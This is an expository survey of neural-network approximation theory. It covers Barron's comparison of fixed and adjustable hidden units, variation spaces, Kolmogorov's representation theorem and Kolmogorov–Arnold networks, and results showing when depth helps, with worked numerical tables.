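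### What no fixed basis can do

Barron also proved that fixed hidden units cannot match this rate on the same class of functions. The proof uses the waves $\cos(2\pi k\cdot x)$ on the unit cube, where $k$ is a nonzero vector of $d$ nonnegative integers. These waves are orthogonal and have equal length, like perpendicular arrows. With two such arrows, the line that comes equally close to both lies at 45 degrees and misses half of each one's squared length. Similarly, $n$ fixed functions span at most $n$ dimensions, so on average they capture at most half of the squared length of $2n$ waves. At least one wave therefore keeps at least half of its squared length as error.

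The number of available waves grows very quickly with the dimension. There are $\binom{m+d}{d}$ lists $k$ whose entries add up to at most $m$, and each of these waves satisfies Barron's condition with constant $C$ if its height is $C/(2\pi m)$. (On the unit cube, the sum of the absolute components of $\omega$ takes the place of $r|\omega|$.) If there are at least $2n$ such waves, some function in the class has an error of at least $C/(4\pi m)$ for any choice of $n$ fixed functions. As $n$ grows, this lower bound falls like

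$$\frac{C}{d}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

For 20 inputs, the two theorems give the following numbers. The first column is the number of fixed functions, and the second is a lower bound on their worst-case error over the class. The third column is a number of sigmoid units sufficient to guarantee this error for every target, and the fourth is the number of weights and offsets in those units.

| Fixed functions | Worst error, at least | Adjustable units that suffice | Their weights and offsets |
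|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.040 $C$ | 632 | 14,000 |
| 5,300 | 0.020 $C$ | 2,527 | 56,000 |
| 444,000 | 0.011 $C$ | 7,738 | 170,000 |
| 15 million | 0.008 $C$ | 15,792 | 350,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many adjustable units. For fixed functions, $n^{-1/20}$ halves only when $n$ grows by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million. That factor applies when $n$ is very large. Within the table, going from 0.040 to 0.020 takes about 46 times as many fixed functions, and the next halving after the second row would take about 290 times as many. The theorems show no advantage for adjustable units in the first row, and if every weight is counted, the advantage appears only in the third row.

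The comparison starts so late because the lower bound contains the factor $1/d$. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2002), in *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation*, identify the omission of this factor from Barron's discussion as a misprint. They also argue that a fair comparison gives both sides the same number of parameters, so that $n$ adjustable units are compared with $n(d+2)$ fixed functions. This changes little in high dimension. For 20 inputs, using 22 times as many fixed functions lowers the bound by only about 14%, because $22^{1/20}$ is about 1.17.

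Bad targets are common. With 20 inputs, there are 53,130 waves whose entries add up to at most 5, and any 5,313 fixed functions capture on average at most a tenth of the waves' squared length. Drawing the hidden units at random and then freezing them doesn't help, since the argument applies to every draw. *On high probability of universal approximation in random basis expansions* (2026) extends the universality of such random units to sparse weight distributions, but doesn't specify how the number of units needed depends on the target.

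### The price of a unique best approximation

Girosi and Poggio's criterion favours radial basis function networks with fixed centres, which always have a unique best approximation in $L^2$. But these networks have a fixed basis, so the first two columns of the table apply to them, as well as to polynomials and to sigmoid networks with fixed hidden units. With many inputs, the best approximation from such a family can have a much larger error than a sigmoid network with adjustable hidden units, even one that is not the best of its size.

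Adjustable hidden units lose their faster rate if one requires a unique best approximation that changes continuously with the target. By Vlasov's theorem, a family in $L^2$ that meets this requirement must be convex. Multiplying all the output weights by a number keeps a network in the family, so the family also contains the sum of any two members, which is twice their midpoint. It is therefore a linear space. If $m$ adjustable numbers describe it, through any of the usual continuous activation functions, it has at most $m$ dimensions. Every member is then a linear combination of the same $m$ or fewer fixed functions, so Barron's lower bound for fixed bases applies.

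The existence of a best approximation does not by itself require a slower rate. In $L^2$, threshold networks of every size have a best approximation, and they also reach Barron's rate. Girosi and Poggio had conceded that reduced computation could outweigh the lack of a best approximation. For functions of many inputs in Barron's class, networks with adjustable hidden units can need far fewer units than networks with fixed ones.

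### How the dimension comes back

The rate $1/\sqrt n$ does not contain $d$, but the constant depends on $d$, and Barron's condition on the functions becomes more restrictive as $d$ grows. The condition holds on bounded regions if all partial derivatives of order $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+2$ are continuous, which for 20 inputs means order 12. For functions this smooth, the classical rate is about $n^{-12/20}$, slightly better than $n^{-1/2}$. Barron acknowledges that the rates are comparable but points out that the classical methods need too many coefficients from the start. A polynomial that is linear in each of 20 variables already has $2^{20}$ coefficients.

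The constant $C_f$ can also be exponentially large in $d$ even when it is finite. Barron notes that this is typical of functions that depend only on the distance from a point, though the Gaussian is an exception. If $C_f$ doubles with every added input, the number of units the bound requires quadruples. But Barron shows that sums, products and polynomials of functions with moderate constants often have moderate constants too, and many functions in engineering are built this way.

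Girosi and Anzellotti extended the result to radial basis function networks with movable centres. They require the target to have the form $f=G*\lambda$, where $G$ is the bump, scaled to have norm 1, and $\lambda$ spreads positive and negative weight over the input space, with total absolute weight $\|\lambda\|$. The target is then an average of bumps $\pm\|\lambda\|\,G(x-t)$, so $n$ bumps with well-chosen centres can approximate it with a squared error of at most about $(\|\lambda\|^2-\|f\|^2)/n$. For sufficiently smooth bumps, including Gaussians, the rate also holds for uniform error, which matters for tasks such as controlling a robot arm, where a large error at a single moment is harmful.

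So the advantage in the table comes from fitting the units to the target and is not specific to sigmoids. But the classes of functions are again narrow. For Gaussian bumps, they include functions made only of waves below some frequency, if the strengths of those waves vary smoothly enough. For another family of bumps, the Bessel–Macdonald kernels, they include all functions with $m$ integrable derivatives, where $m$ is even and larger than $d$. Girosi and Anzellotti point out that polynomials already reach the rate $1/n$ for functions with $d$ bounded derivatives. They regard the escape from the curse of dimensionality as "apparent", because the function spaces become "more and more constrained" as the dimension increases.

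Mhaskar and colleagues also object that a sampling proof shows that a good network exists, but not what one has to know about the target to find it, or whether the network depends continuously on that information. They therefore call it misleading to say that such theorems overcome the curse of dimensionality. Their objection doesn't affect Barron's comparison between fixed and adjustable units, which concerns only which functions the networks can represent. But it weakens the inference that sigmoid networks will do well in practice on problems with many inputs.

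### Variation spaces

Barron's condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Every function with finite $C_f$ has a continuous slope, so the condition excludes a single threshold unit and a single ReLU unit, which a network can represent exactly. The sampling argument leads to a better class, the functions with finite variation. The variation of $f$ with respect to a family of units is the smallest $V$ for which $f$ is a limit of averages of the functions $\pm Vg$, with $g$ in the family. Kůrková introduced this definition in 1997, extending one Barron had given for threshold units. The functions with finite variation form a variation space, and those that satisfy a condition of Barron's type form a smaller space, now called a Barron space.

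A single unit has variation at most 1. If the units are orthogonal waves of norm 1, the variation is the sum of the absolute values of the waves' coefficients. For threshold units with one input, the variation is, up to a constant factor, the total amount the function rises and falls, which can be finite even if the function has jumps. In all these cases the error with $n$ units is at most $Vb/\sqrt n$, where $V$ is the variation and $b$ is again the largest norm of a unit.

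Kůrková and Sanguineti proved that for any $n$ fixed functions on the unit cube, there is a single threshold unit that these functions approximate with an error of at least order $1/(d\,n^{1/d})$. One adjustable unit would represent it exactly. The contrast is even greater for sine units. The waves $\sin(2\pi kx)$ for $k=1,2,3,\dots$ are orthogonal and of equal size, so any finite number of fixed functions will approximate some wave hardly better than zero does.

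The variation $V$ can also grow exponentially with the dimension $d$. Suppose each of the $2^d$ corners of a cube is assigned the value 1 or −1 at random. Single threshold units can produce at most $2^{d^2}$ different patterns on these corners, too few for any of them to resemble a typical random pattern. A standard probability estimate then shows that the variation of the random function is almost certainly at least $2^{d/2}/(1.2\,d)$. This lower bound is about 43 for 20 inputs, but about $10^{13}$ for 100 inputs, where an error bound of $V/\sqrt n$ is useless. Kůrková and Sanguineti call the term "dimension-independent" misleading for this reason.

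### Sharp rates

For a general family of units, $1/\sqrt n$ is the best possible rate, but particular units can do slightly better. Mhaskar and colleagues' survey of March 2026 gives the current state. For the variation space of ReLU units, Jonathan Siegel and Jinchao Xu proved that the $L^2$ error falls like

$$n^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2d}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and that no faster rate is possible for the whole space. With one input this is $n^{-2}$, the familiar rate for broken lines. With 20 inputs the exponent is 0.575, so halving the error takes 3.3 times as many units instead of 4. As $d$ grows, the improvement disappears. In high dimension a network with one hidden layer therefore escapes the million-fold factor but still converges slowly, since every further decimal digit of accuracy costs nearly a hundred times as many units.

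Siegel and Xu's proof does not control how the constant depends on $d$, so the constant in the faster rate could grow exponentially with $d$. Mhaskar and colleagues report a proof of the ReLU rate with constants that grow at most polynomially in $d$. In their view, most improved rates lack this control of the constant.

A method that adds one unit at a time can also reach the faster rates if it refits all the output weights after each addition. *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (2021) proves this and confirms the predicted rate in experiments with threshold units and two inputs. Jones's method keeps the network's variation below a fixed limit because every step is an average. Refitting does not guarantee such a limit in general, so the faster rates can again come with large output weights that nearly cancel.

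### A finite network as the optimum

One can also use the variation as a penalty. For ReLU units this is what weight decay does. For a unit with input weights $w$ and output weight $c$,

$$\tfrac12\big(c^2+|w|^2\big)\ge|c|\,|w|,$$

with equality when the two are equally large, which rescaling a ReLU unit can always achieve. Training that penalizes the squares of the weights, but not the offsets, therefore ends up penalizing the sum of the products $|c_i||w_i|$. This sum is the variation of the network if one does not count straight-line terms.

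In 2021 Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak studied how to minimize the misfit at $N$ data points plus $\lambda$ times this variation over all functions whose variation is finite, including networks with infinitely many units. They proved that one of the solutions is a finite ReLU network, with no more hidden units than data points, plus a straight-line term. Finitely many units are enough because each unit's outputs at the data points form a point in $N$ dimensions, and the outputs of an infinite network are an average of such points. By a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, at most $N+1$ of the points can produce the same average, and at an optimum $N$ are enough.

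The three data points from the regularization example, with values 0, 1 and 0 at $x=0$, 1 and 2, illustrate this. With one input, the penalty is the total change in slope. At $\lambda=0$, the function $x-2\,[x-1]_+$ uses a single hidden unit to fit the data exactly with the smallest possible penalty, 2. At $\lambda=0.1$, the optimum still has one unit and takes the values 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at the data points. For $\lambda\ge 2/3$, the optimum is the constant 1/3, which needs no hidden units. A regularization network would keep a bump at every data point, however large $\lambda$ is.

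The optimum need not be unique. Take the values 0, 1, 3 and 6 at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Joining the points with straight lines gives slopes of 1, 2 and 3, so the slope changes by 2 in total. Extending the first and last lines until they meet at $x=1.5$ also fits all four points with the same total change, but uses one hidden unit instead of two. The first function equals 2 at $x=1.5$ and the second equals 1.5. Many smooth curves between them fit equally well with the same penalty, so finite networks are not the only solutions. A penalty on the variation guarantees an optimum while letting the hidden units adapt to the data, but it gives up the uniqueness that a fixed basis has in $L^2$.

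## Kolmogorov's exact representation and the networks built on it

The networks discussed so far can only come close to most targets. In 1957 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that a formula with a fixed number of one-variable functions reproduces every continuous function exactly. For each number of inputs $d\ge2$ there are continuous, increasing functions $h_{pq}$ such that every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube has the form

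$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\sum_{q=1}^{2d+1}g_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d}h_{pq}(x_p)\Big),$$

where the outer functions $g_q$ are continuous too. The inner functions $h_{pq}$ are the same for every target, and only the $g_q$ depend on $f$. For two inputs there are ten inner and five outer functions, and the inputs meet only through addition. Addition can do more than it seems to. For positive numbers, $x_1x_2=e^{\ln x_1+\ln x_2}$, which takes a single outer function.

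In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that the solutions of $x^7+ax^3+bx^2+cx+1=0$, as functions of $a$, $b$ and $c$, cannot be built from continuous functions of two variables. Vladimir Arnold refuted this, and Kolmogorov's theorem went further by using only continuous functions of one variable and addition.

### Two inputs in one number

A simplified version shows how one-variable functions can represent a function of several variables. Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, interleaves the digits of the inputs, so 0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751. This number is the sum of 0.2050 and 0.0701, each of which depends on only one input because it is that input with zeros inserted between the digits. A single outer function can then recover both inputs from the sum and return the value of $f$, even if $f$ is not continuous.

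These functions jump, however. Interleaved numbers just below 0.2 begin 0.1999 and stand for inputs close to 0.2 and 1, while 0.2 stands for the inputs 0.2 and 0. If the target is simply $x_2$, the outer function therefore drops from 1 to 0 at that point. Kolmogorov's $2d+1$ terms avoid such jumps, but the functions remain very rough. David Sprecher's 1965 version guarantees only that, for two inputs, a change of $\delta$ in an input changes the inner function by at most a constant times $\delta^{0.387}$. Under this bound, a change of one millionth could change the function by about half a percent of that constant.

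### "Irrelevant"

In 1987, two years before the universality proofs for sigmoid networks, Robert Hecht-Nielsen interpreted Kolmogorov's formula as a neural network. For $d$ inputs, the network has $2d+1$ hidden units, each of which adds up functions of the inputs, and the output adds up functions of the hidden units. With ten inputs, 21 hidden units would represent every continuous function exactly. Several outputs could share the same inner functions. Funahashi credits the same observation to Uesaka in 1971 and Poggio in 1983, and notes that the units do not apply a given sigmoid.

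Girosi and Poggio (1989) rejected this reading in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*, and made the same case in their July memo. A network that learns from noisy examples has to be smooth, since otherwise a tiny error in the input can change the output completely. But Gennadi Henkin and Anatoli Vitushkin had shown in the 1960s that the inner functions in Kolmogorov's representation cannot be smooth.

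The amount of information involved makes this plausible. Recording a function of one variable with bounded slope to an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 bits, and a function of two variables takes on the order of 10,000. A fixed number of smooth one-variable functions cannot hold that much information. Rough functions can store it in their fine detail, as the interleaved digits do, but a computer with finite precision loses that detail. Buma Fridman proved in 1967 that the inner functions can have bounded slopes, although they still cannot be continuously differentiable, so the memo's phrase "highly nonsmooth" is a little too strong.

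The memo's other objection is that the whole shape of each outer function $g_q$ depends on the target, whereas a network for learning has fixed units and a list of adjustable numbers. Poggio and Girosi note that describing the outer functions takes at least as many bits as describing $f$ itself. The count of 21 hidden units therefore does not measure how hard the target is to represent. They called a usable exact representation hopeless, but added that Vitushkin's results do not rule out good approximations by multilayer networks.

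### "Relevant"

Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, took up that possibility. Rough functions are usually limits of smooth ones, and a network only has to approximate. Kolmogorov's construction also suits sigmoids, because it only requires the one-variable functions to take prescribed values on finitely many intervals, which a staircase of steep sigmoids can do.

For two inputs, the construction uses one staircase function of each input, with wide flat steps and steep rises. Their sum is constant on each of many small boxes, separated by narrow gaps where one of the staircases is rising. If no two boxes have the same sum, an outer staircase function can map each box's sum to the target's value there. This does not handle the gaps, so Kůrková uses $m$ copies with shifted staircases. Each coordinate lies on a rise in at most one copy, so every point falls into a gap in at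 most two copies.

Each of the $m$ copies supplies $1/(m-2)$ of the target's value. At every point at least $m-2$ copies are right, and these add up to the full value. The other two can add an error of at most $2/(m-2)$ of the target's largest value. With Kolmogorov's five copies this bound is two thirds, and each repetition of the procedure on the remaining error multiplies it by about two thirds. The exact formula is the limit of infinitely many repetitions. With 202 copies, a single round reduces this part of the error to 1%.

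The result is a sigmoid network with two hidden layers. Kůrková (1992), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks*, counts $dm(m+1)$ units in the first layer and $m^2(m+1)^d$ in the second. Suppose a target function of two variables takes values between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the larger of the changes in its inputs. An error of 0.1 then requires $m=41$, or 3,444 units in the first layer and about three million in the second. Cutting the square into 25 smaller squares and using a constant on each gives the same accuracy. Schmidt-Hieber calculates that the construction needs more than $m^{4+d}$ weights, where about $m^d$ would be enough.

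Kůrková answered both objections for approximation, but they still stand for exact representation. The functions are smooth if the sigmoid is, and only the output weights depend on the particular target. All other weights are the same for every target of a given size and rate of change, so learning reduces to linear regression. Because the basis is fixed, a closest network exists, but the number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Kůrková acknowledged that one hidden layer was already known to suffice and defended the construction for its directness.

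### Functions on the connections

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) revived the idea in *KAN*, which introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). A KAN replaces each weight of an ordinary network with a learned one-variable function, so the nodes only add. Each function is a cubic spline on a grid of $G$ intervals, plus a multiple of the fixed function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which helps training. The spline is a weighted sum of $G+3$ local bumps, and training adjusts the coefficients.

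The target $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$, for example, needs only three connections, which learn $\sin(\pi x)$, $y^2$ and the exponential. With ten intervals each, their splines have 39 coefficients in total. Training can start on a coarse grid and continue on a finer one once the finer splines have been fitted to the coarse ones.

Liu and colleagues responded to the 1989 criticism by allowing any number of layers and nodes, and by assuming that functions in science and daily life are mostly smooth and built from simple parts. In their main theorem, they prove that if a KAN with smooth enough functions on its connections represents the target exactly, then replacing those functions with cubic splines on $G$ intervals gives an error of at most $C\,G^{-4}$. Doubling $G$ divides this bound by 16, whatever the number of inputs. They describe this as beating the curse of dimensionality, although the constant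 $C$ depends on the representation and can grow with the dimension.

The theorem about KANs does not use Kolmogorov's theorem. It assumes that the target has a smooth representation, whereas Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees a representation for every target but not a smooth one. KANs have a finite list of coefficients, so the objection about outer functions does not apply to them. The objection about smoothness still does, and it removes the guarantee that a network of fixed shape can represent everything. One of Liu and colleagues' own tests supports this. The target was a function of four variables, the exponential of the average of $\sin(\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2))$ and $\sin(\pi(x_3^2+x_4^2))$. A KAN with a single middle layer of nine nodes, exactly the shape in Kolmogorov's formula, did much worse on it than a deeper KAN with two middle layers of two nodes each.

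On five formulas with known smooth representations, one of them with 100 inputs, the error of KANs fell almost as fast as the theorem predicts. The error of ordinary networks fell more slowly and soon levelled off. These cases favoured KANs because the experimenters knew the right shape of the KAN in advance. On 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, for which they did not know the shape, KANs still had lower errors than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters.

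### What KANs can and cannot approximate

KANs are universal approximators because they include sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, which have affine functions on the first set of connections and multiples of the sigmoid on the second. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, Ismailov (2026) proves that if every connection carries either an affine function or one fixed continuous function $\sigma$, networks of unlimited depth are universal exactly when $\sigma$ is not affine. For example, $t^2$ fails with one hidden layer but works with unlimited depth, because repeated squaring raises the degree and products can be written as differences of squares. Ismailov also proves that spline KANs are universal even when the spline degree and the grid are fixed in advance.

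Here again, universality does not determine how large a network must be. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that spline KANs of any depth suffer from the curse of dimensionality on the class of all functions with a given number of bounded derivatives. Every cubic spline is a weighted sum of shifted copies of $\max(t,0)^3$, so a KAN with $P$ coefficients equals an ordinary network with that activation function and at most a constant times $P^2$ weights.

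A function on the cube can be built from $N^d$ small bumps, $N$ along each side, with each bump switched on or off independently. An architecture that approximates all these functions must be able to produce every on-off pattern. An architecture with $W$ weights can produce every pattern on at most about $W^2$ points, so $P$ must be at least of order $N^{d/4}$. Ignoring constants, ten bumps per side require at least 100,000 coefficients for 20 inputs and ten billion for 40. The bound holds even if the coefficients depend discontinuously on the target, so packing many numbers into one weight cannot get around it.

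### Comparisons at equal size

A connection in a KAN has more parameters and needs far more arithmetic than one in an ordinary network. By the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a connection using a cubic spline with five intervals has 11 parameters and needs about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with one parameter and two operations in an ordinary network. *PowerMLP* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports more than 20 operations per parameter for KANs and fewer than two for ReLU networks.

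Yu and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of network at equal numbers of parameters and at equal numbers of operations. They trained many sizes of each and kept the best test result at each parameter or operation count. Ordinary networks won on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and six of eight general machine-learning datasets. They also won on one of the two text datasets, and the result on the other was unclear. On eight formulas from the original KAN paper, KANs won seven at equal parameters. At equal operations they won two, lost one and roughly tied the rest.

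Ordinary networks with splines as activation functions matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. The advantage on formulas thus seems to come from the splines, and placing them on the connections rather than in the units seems to matter little. Yu and colleagues also trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits, one after another. Liu and colleagues had reported that KANs avoid forgetting earlier tasks when learning a series of one-dimensional functions. But with about 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 0%, 0% and 95% accuracy on the three groups of digits, compared with 74%, 65% and 88% for the ordinary network.

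Ni and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks to find when each does better. Their targets were sums of one-variable functions, each applied to a weighted sum of $s$ of the inputs. With 16 inputs and squares as the one-variable functions, KANs had a large advantage at $s=1$, where no inputs interact. For larger $s$, the advantage shrank sharply, and ordinary networks usually did better at the smallest budgets. At the largest budget tested, KANs were ahead in all these cases.

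They also tested both kinds of network on handwritten digits, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network's accuracy on the training images with those labels measures how much it can memorize. Guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

| Parameters, at most | True labels, ReLU | True labels, KAN | Random labels, ReLU | Random labels, KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
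| 5,000 | 87.5% | 54.8% | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| 20,000 | 94.9% | 89.6% | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 47.6% | 16.9% |
| 500,000 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 19.4% |

On the true labels the gap nearly closes as the networks grow, but on random labels it widens. Ni and colleagues also used the known decompositions to rebuild KANs for four of the original five formulas, then converted them into ordinary networks that compute the same functions. The converted networks have more parameters but are just as accurate. Part of the contrast that Liu and colleagues found must therefore come from the solutions reached in training rather than from limits on what ordinary networks can represent.

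### Gaussians on the connections

Evaluating splines is slow, so several groups have replaced them with one-dimensional radial basis functions. In *Free-RBF-KAN*, Chiu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) give each connection a sum of Gaussians whose centres and widths are also learned. Their proof of universality follows Kůrková's approach for sigmoids, starting from Kolmogorov's formula and replacing each one-variable function with a close enough sum of Gaussians. The middle layer needs only $2d+1$ nodes, but the proof gives no bound on the number of Gaussians per connection, and Kolmogorov's rough functions may need very many.

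Learned centres also bring back the problem of merging units. A network of this kind with a single connection and no extra terms is a radial basis function network with one input and movable centres, so some targets have no best approximation. If the grid is fixed, the functions that a single connection can represent form a finite-dimensional linear space, so every target has a best approximation. Fixed grids don't guarantee this in deeper networks, because two nearly equal nodes can still form a difference quotient.

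In one test, Chiu and colleagues approximate a target that adds $\cos(4\pi x)$ to a function of $y$ with sharp corners, made of two sine waves and the term $|\sin(3\pi y^2)|$. The networks have five middle nodes and learn from 16,384 data points. Gaussians on fixed grids gave a much lower error than splines on fixed grids, with fewer parameters. Gaussians with learned centres did about as well as splines with learned grids, again with fewer parameters. But the target is a sum of one-variable functions, the kind on which Ni and colleagues found KANs strongest. The test measures how well the networks fit one-variable curves with sharp corners, and gives little evidence about targets whose inputs interact.

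## Deep networks and functions built from simple parts

KANs did best on targets made of smooth functions of one variable. Ordinary deep networks can also exploit this structure because each layer can reuse what earlier layers have computed, whereas a shallow network (one with a single hidden layer) can only add up the outputs of its units.

### Squaring with sawtooths

The simplest example is $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, for which Yarotsky published a ReLU construction in 2017. It starts with the tooth

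$$g(x)=2\,[x]_+-4\,[x-\tfrac12]_+ ,$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 at $x=1/2$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Because $g$ runs through all values from 0 to 1 twice, $g(g(x))$ has two teeth and $g(g(g(x)))$ has four. Composing the tooth $s$ times gives a sawtooth $g_s$ with $2^{s-1}$ teeth, and it takes only $2s$ units.

These sawtooths are exactly the corrections that turn a straight line into a parabola. Suppose we join points of the parabola at spacing $h$ with straight lines. Halfway between two neighbouring points, the line lies $h^2/4$ above the parabola. The gap is the same everywhere because the parabola bends equally everywhere. Adding the midpoints as new corners therefore lowers the broken line by a row of equal teeth of height $h^2/4$. Starting from the single line $y=x$ and doing this $m$ times gives

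$$f_m(x)=x-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{g_s(x)}{4^s},$$

which exceeds $x^2$ by at most $2^{-2m-2}$. Each further composition divides the error by four, and five compositions bring it to 0.00024. At $x=0.3$, for example, the five sawtooths have the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and $f_5$ is 0.09023 instead of 0.09.

From the second layer on, one extra unit carries the running sum, so $m$ compositions take $3m-1$ units. A shallow ReLU network with $N$ units computes a broken line with at most $N+1$ pieces, and the best broken line with $P$ pieces has a uniform error of $1/(8P^2)$. Together these give a lower bound on the number of units a shallow network needs for the same accuracy.

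| Compositions | Error | Units in the deep network | Units in a shallow one, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00024 | 14 | 22 |
| 9 | 0.00000095 | 26 | 362 |
| 19 | 0.00000000000091 | 56 | 370,000 |

The comparison holds only for ReLUs. Three sigmoid units in one layer can approximate $x^2$ arbitrarily closely, but their output weights grow without bound as the error shrinks, while no weight in the deep network exceeds 4.

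Squares also give products. For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1,

$$xy=\Big(\frac{x+y}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{|x-y|}{2}\Big)^2,$$

so two squaring networks side by side can multiply. The error is no larger than for one square, because both networks err upwards and the errors partly cancel. With multiplication available, deep ReLU networks can build polynomials, which is the order in which Petersen and Zech present the subject.

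### Waves that few layers cannot follow

In 2016 Matus Telgarsky used the same sawtooth as a target. Composing the tooth 20 times takes 40 units and gives a wave that crosses the height 1/2 more than a million times. A shallow ReLU network with 262,143 units has at most 262,144 straight pieces, and each piece crosses that height at most once. The network therefore stays on the opposite side of 1/2 from the wave over at least a quarter of the wave's half-teeth. Its average gap from the wave is at least about 0.06, while the constant function 1/2 has an average gap of 0.25.

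Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces, but a network with $L$ layers and $2^L$ units still has at most $2^{L^2}$ pieces. Composing the tooth $L^2+2$ times gives four times as many. It follows that some functions need only on the order of $L^2$ layers and units, while every ReLU network with at most $L$ layers and $2^L$ units misses them by at least a fixed amount. This is Telgarsky's theorem in the form that appears in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The counting argument gives an average gap of at least 1/32.

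*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) objects that the result concerns only approximation and depends on extreme oscillations. For $L=10$, for example, the target composes the tooth 102 times and is exactly 0 at every multiple of $2^{-53}$. Every double-precision number between 1/2 and 1 is such a multiple, so a computer working in double precision cannot distinguish the target from zero on that half of the interval.

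In the same year, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a separation that needs less depth. It uses functions of the distance from a point, which a network with two hidden layers can represent with a number of units polynomial in the number of inputs, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many.

### Functions built as trees

Mhaskar and Poggio looked for a whole class of functions that favour depth, and proved their main theorem in 2016. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, review it and its extensions. The class consists of functions built as a binary tree of two-variable parts. With eight inputs, for example, four parts each combine two neighbouring inputs,

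$$y_i=a_i(x_{2i-1},x_{2i}),\qquad i=1,2,3,4,$$

two more parts combine these results in pairs, and a seventh part gives the output:

$$z_1=b_1(y_1,y_2),\qquad z_2=b_2(y_3,y_4),\qquad f=c(z_1,z_2).$$

With $d$ inputs there are $d-1$ parts. Suppose each part has continuous partial derivatives up to order $m$, and the sizes of the part and its derivatives add up to at most 1. For functions of $d$ variables with this much smoothness and no other known structure, a shallow network needs on the order of $e^{-d/m}$ units to guarantee a uniform error $e$. A deep network with the same tree shape as the function needs on the order of $(d-1)\,e^{-2/m}$ units for the same error.

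The proof applies the shallow result to each of the $d-1$ parts. Each part is a function of two variables, so it needs on the order of $e^{-2/m}$ units. Because the slopes of a part add up to at most 1, errors of size $e$ in its two inputs change its output by at most $e$, and approximating the part adds at most another $e$. The total error after the three levels of the example is therefore at most $3e$. The argument needs uniform error, because a layer with a small average error could still have a large error at the points the next layer uses.

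For $d=8$ and $e=0.1$, the formulas give the following numbers, constants aside.

| Derivatives $m$ | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 |

Depth helps most when the parts are rough. If the parts have as many derivatives as the function has inputs, their smoothness alone is enough to avoid the curse of dimensionality. Steep parts weaken the guarantee because they can amplify errors from earlier levels. If errors can double at each level, the error bound for ten levels is 5,120 times the error of a single part.

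The theorem extends to parts with any fixed number of inputs and to trees of any shape. It also covers functions of few variables that can be split into simpler parts. For instance, $|x^2-y^2|$ has corners, so a general bound for two variables gives on the order of $e^{-2}$ units. Treating the function as a polynomial followed by an absolute value reduces this to the order of $e^{-1}$ units.

### Do shallow networks really need so many?

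The shallow column of the table gives the network size needed to handle every function with $m$ derivatives. The tree functions are a small subset of these, and a smaller shallow network might be able to approximate them. Poggio and colleagues say it "seems natural to assume" exponential lower bounds for this subset too, but their evidence is mixed.

Their Theorem 5 is meant to show a gap between shallow and deep networks for functions of the form $f_2(f_1(x))$. It gives a lower bound of about $2^{-N/(d-1)}$ on the worst error of shallow networks with $N$ units, and an upper bound of about $N^{-4/d}$ for deep ones. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.00005 and 0.1 for $d=8$ and $N=100$, so they don't rule out that the shallow networks are more accurate.

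Poggio and colleagues also claim that deep networks need exponentially fewer units than shallow ones for parity, the product of $d$ inputs that are each 1 or −1. They rely on a theorem of Johan Håstad about circuits of AND and OR gates, which does not carry over to these networks because hidden units can add. The product depends only on the sum of the inputs, and it alternates between 1 and −1 as that sum rises. For eight inputs, one layer of eight ReLU units can form a zigzag that reproduces the product exactly. A deep network that computes it as a tree of pairwise products, each calculated as $|x+y|-1$, uses 14 units.

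Depth reduces the number of units needed to multiply arbitrary real numbers. Four smooth units can approximate the product of two numbers arbitrarily closely with a difference quotient, so a tree of seven pairwise products can multiply eight numbers with 28 units. Applying the same difference quotient to all eight at once takes $2^8=256$ units, and the output weights grow like $1/h^8$ instead of $1/h^2$ as the step $h$ shrinks. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick showed that a single hidden layer needs at least $2^d$ smooth units to approximate the product of $d$ numbers with arbitrarily small error.

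### Every efficient computation is a tree of small steps

Poggio proposed an explanation of why deep learning works, based on the theorem. In *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2023), he called the structure of the target function the key principle underlying machine learning. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, define a function of $d$ variables as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many parts, each depending on at most a fixed number of variables. The parts need not form a tree, since several later parts may use the same result.

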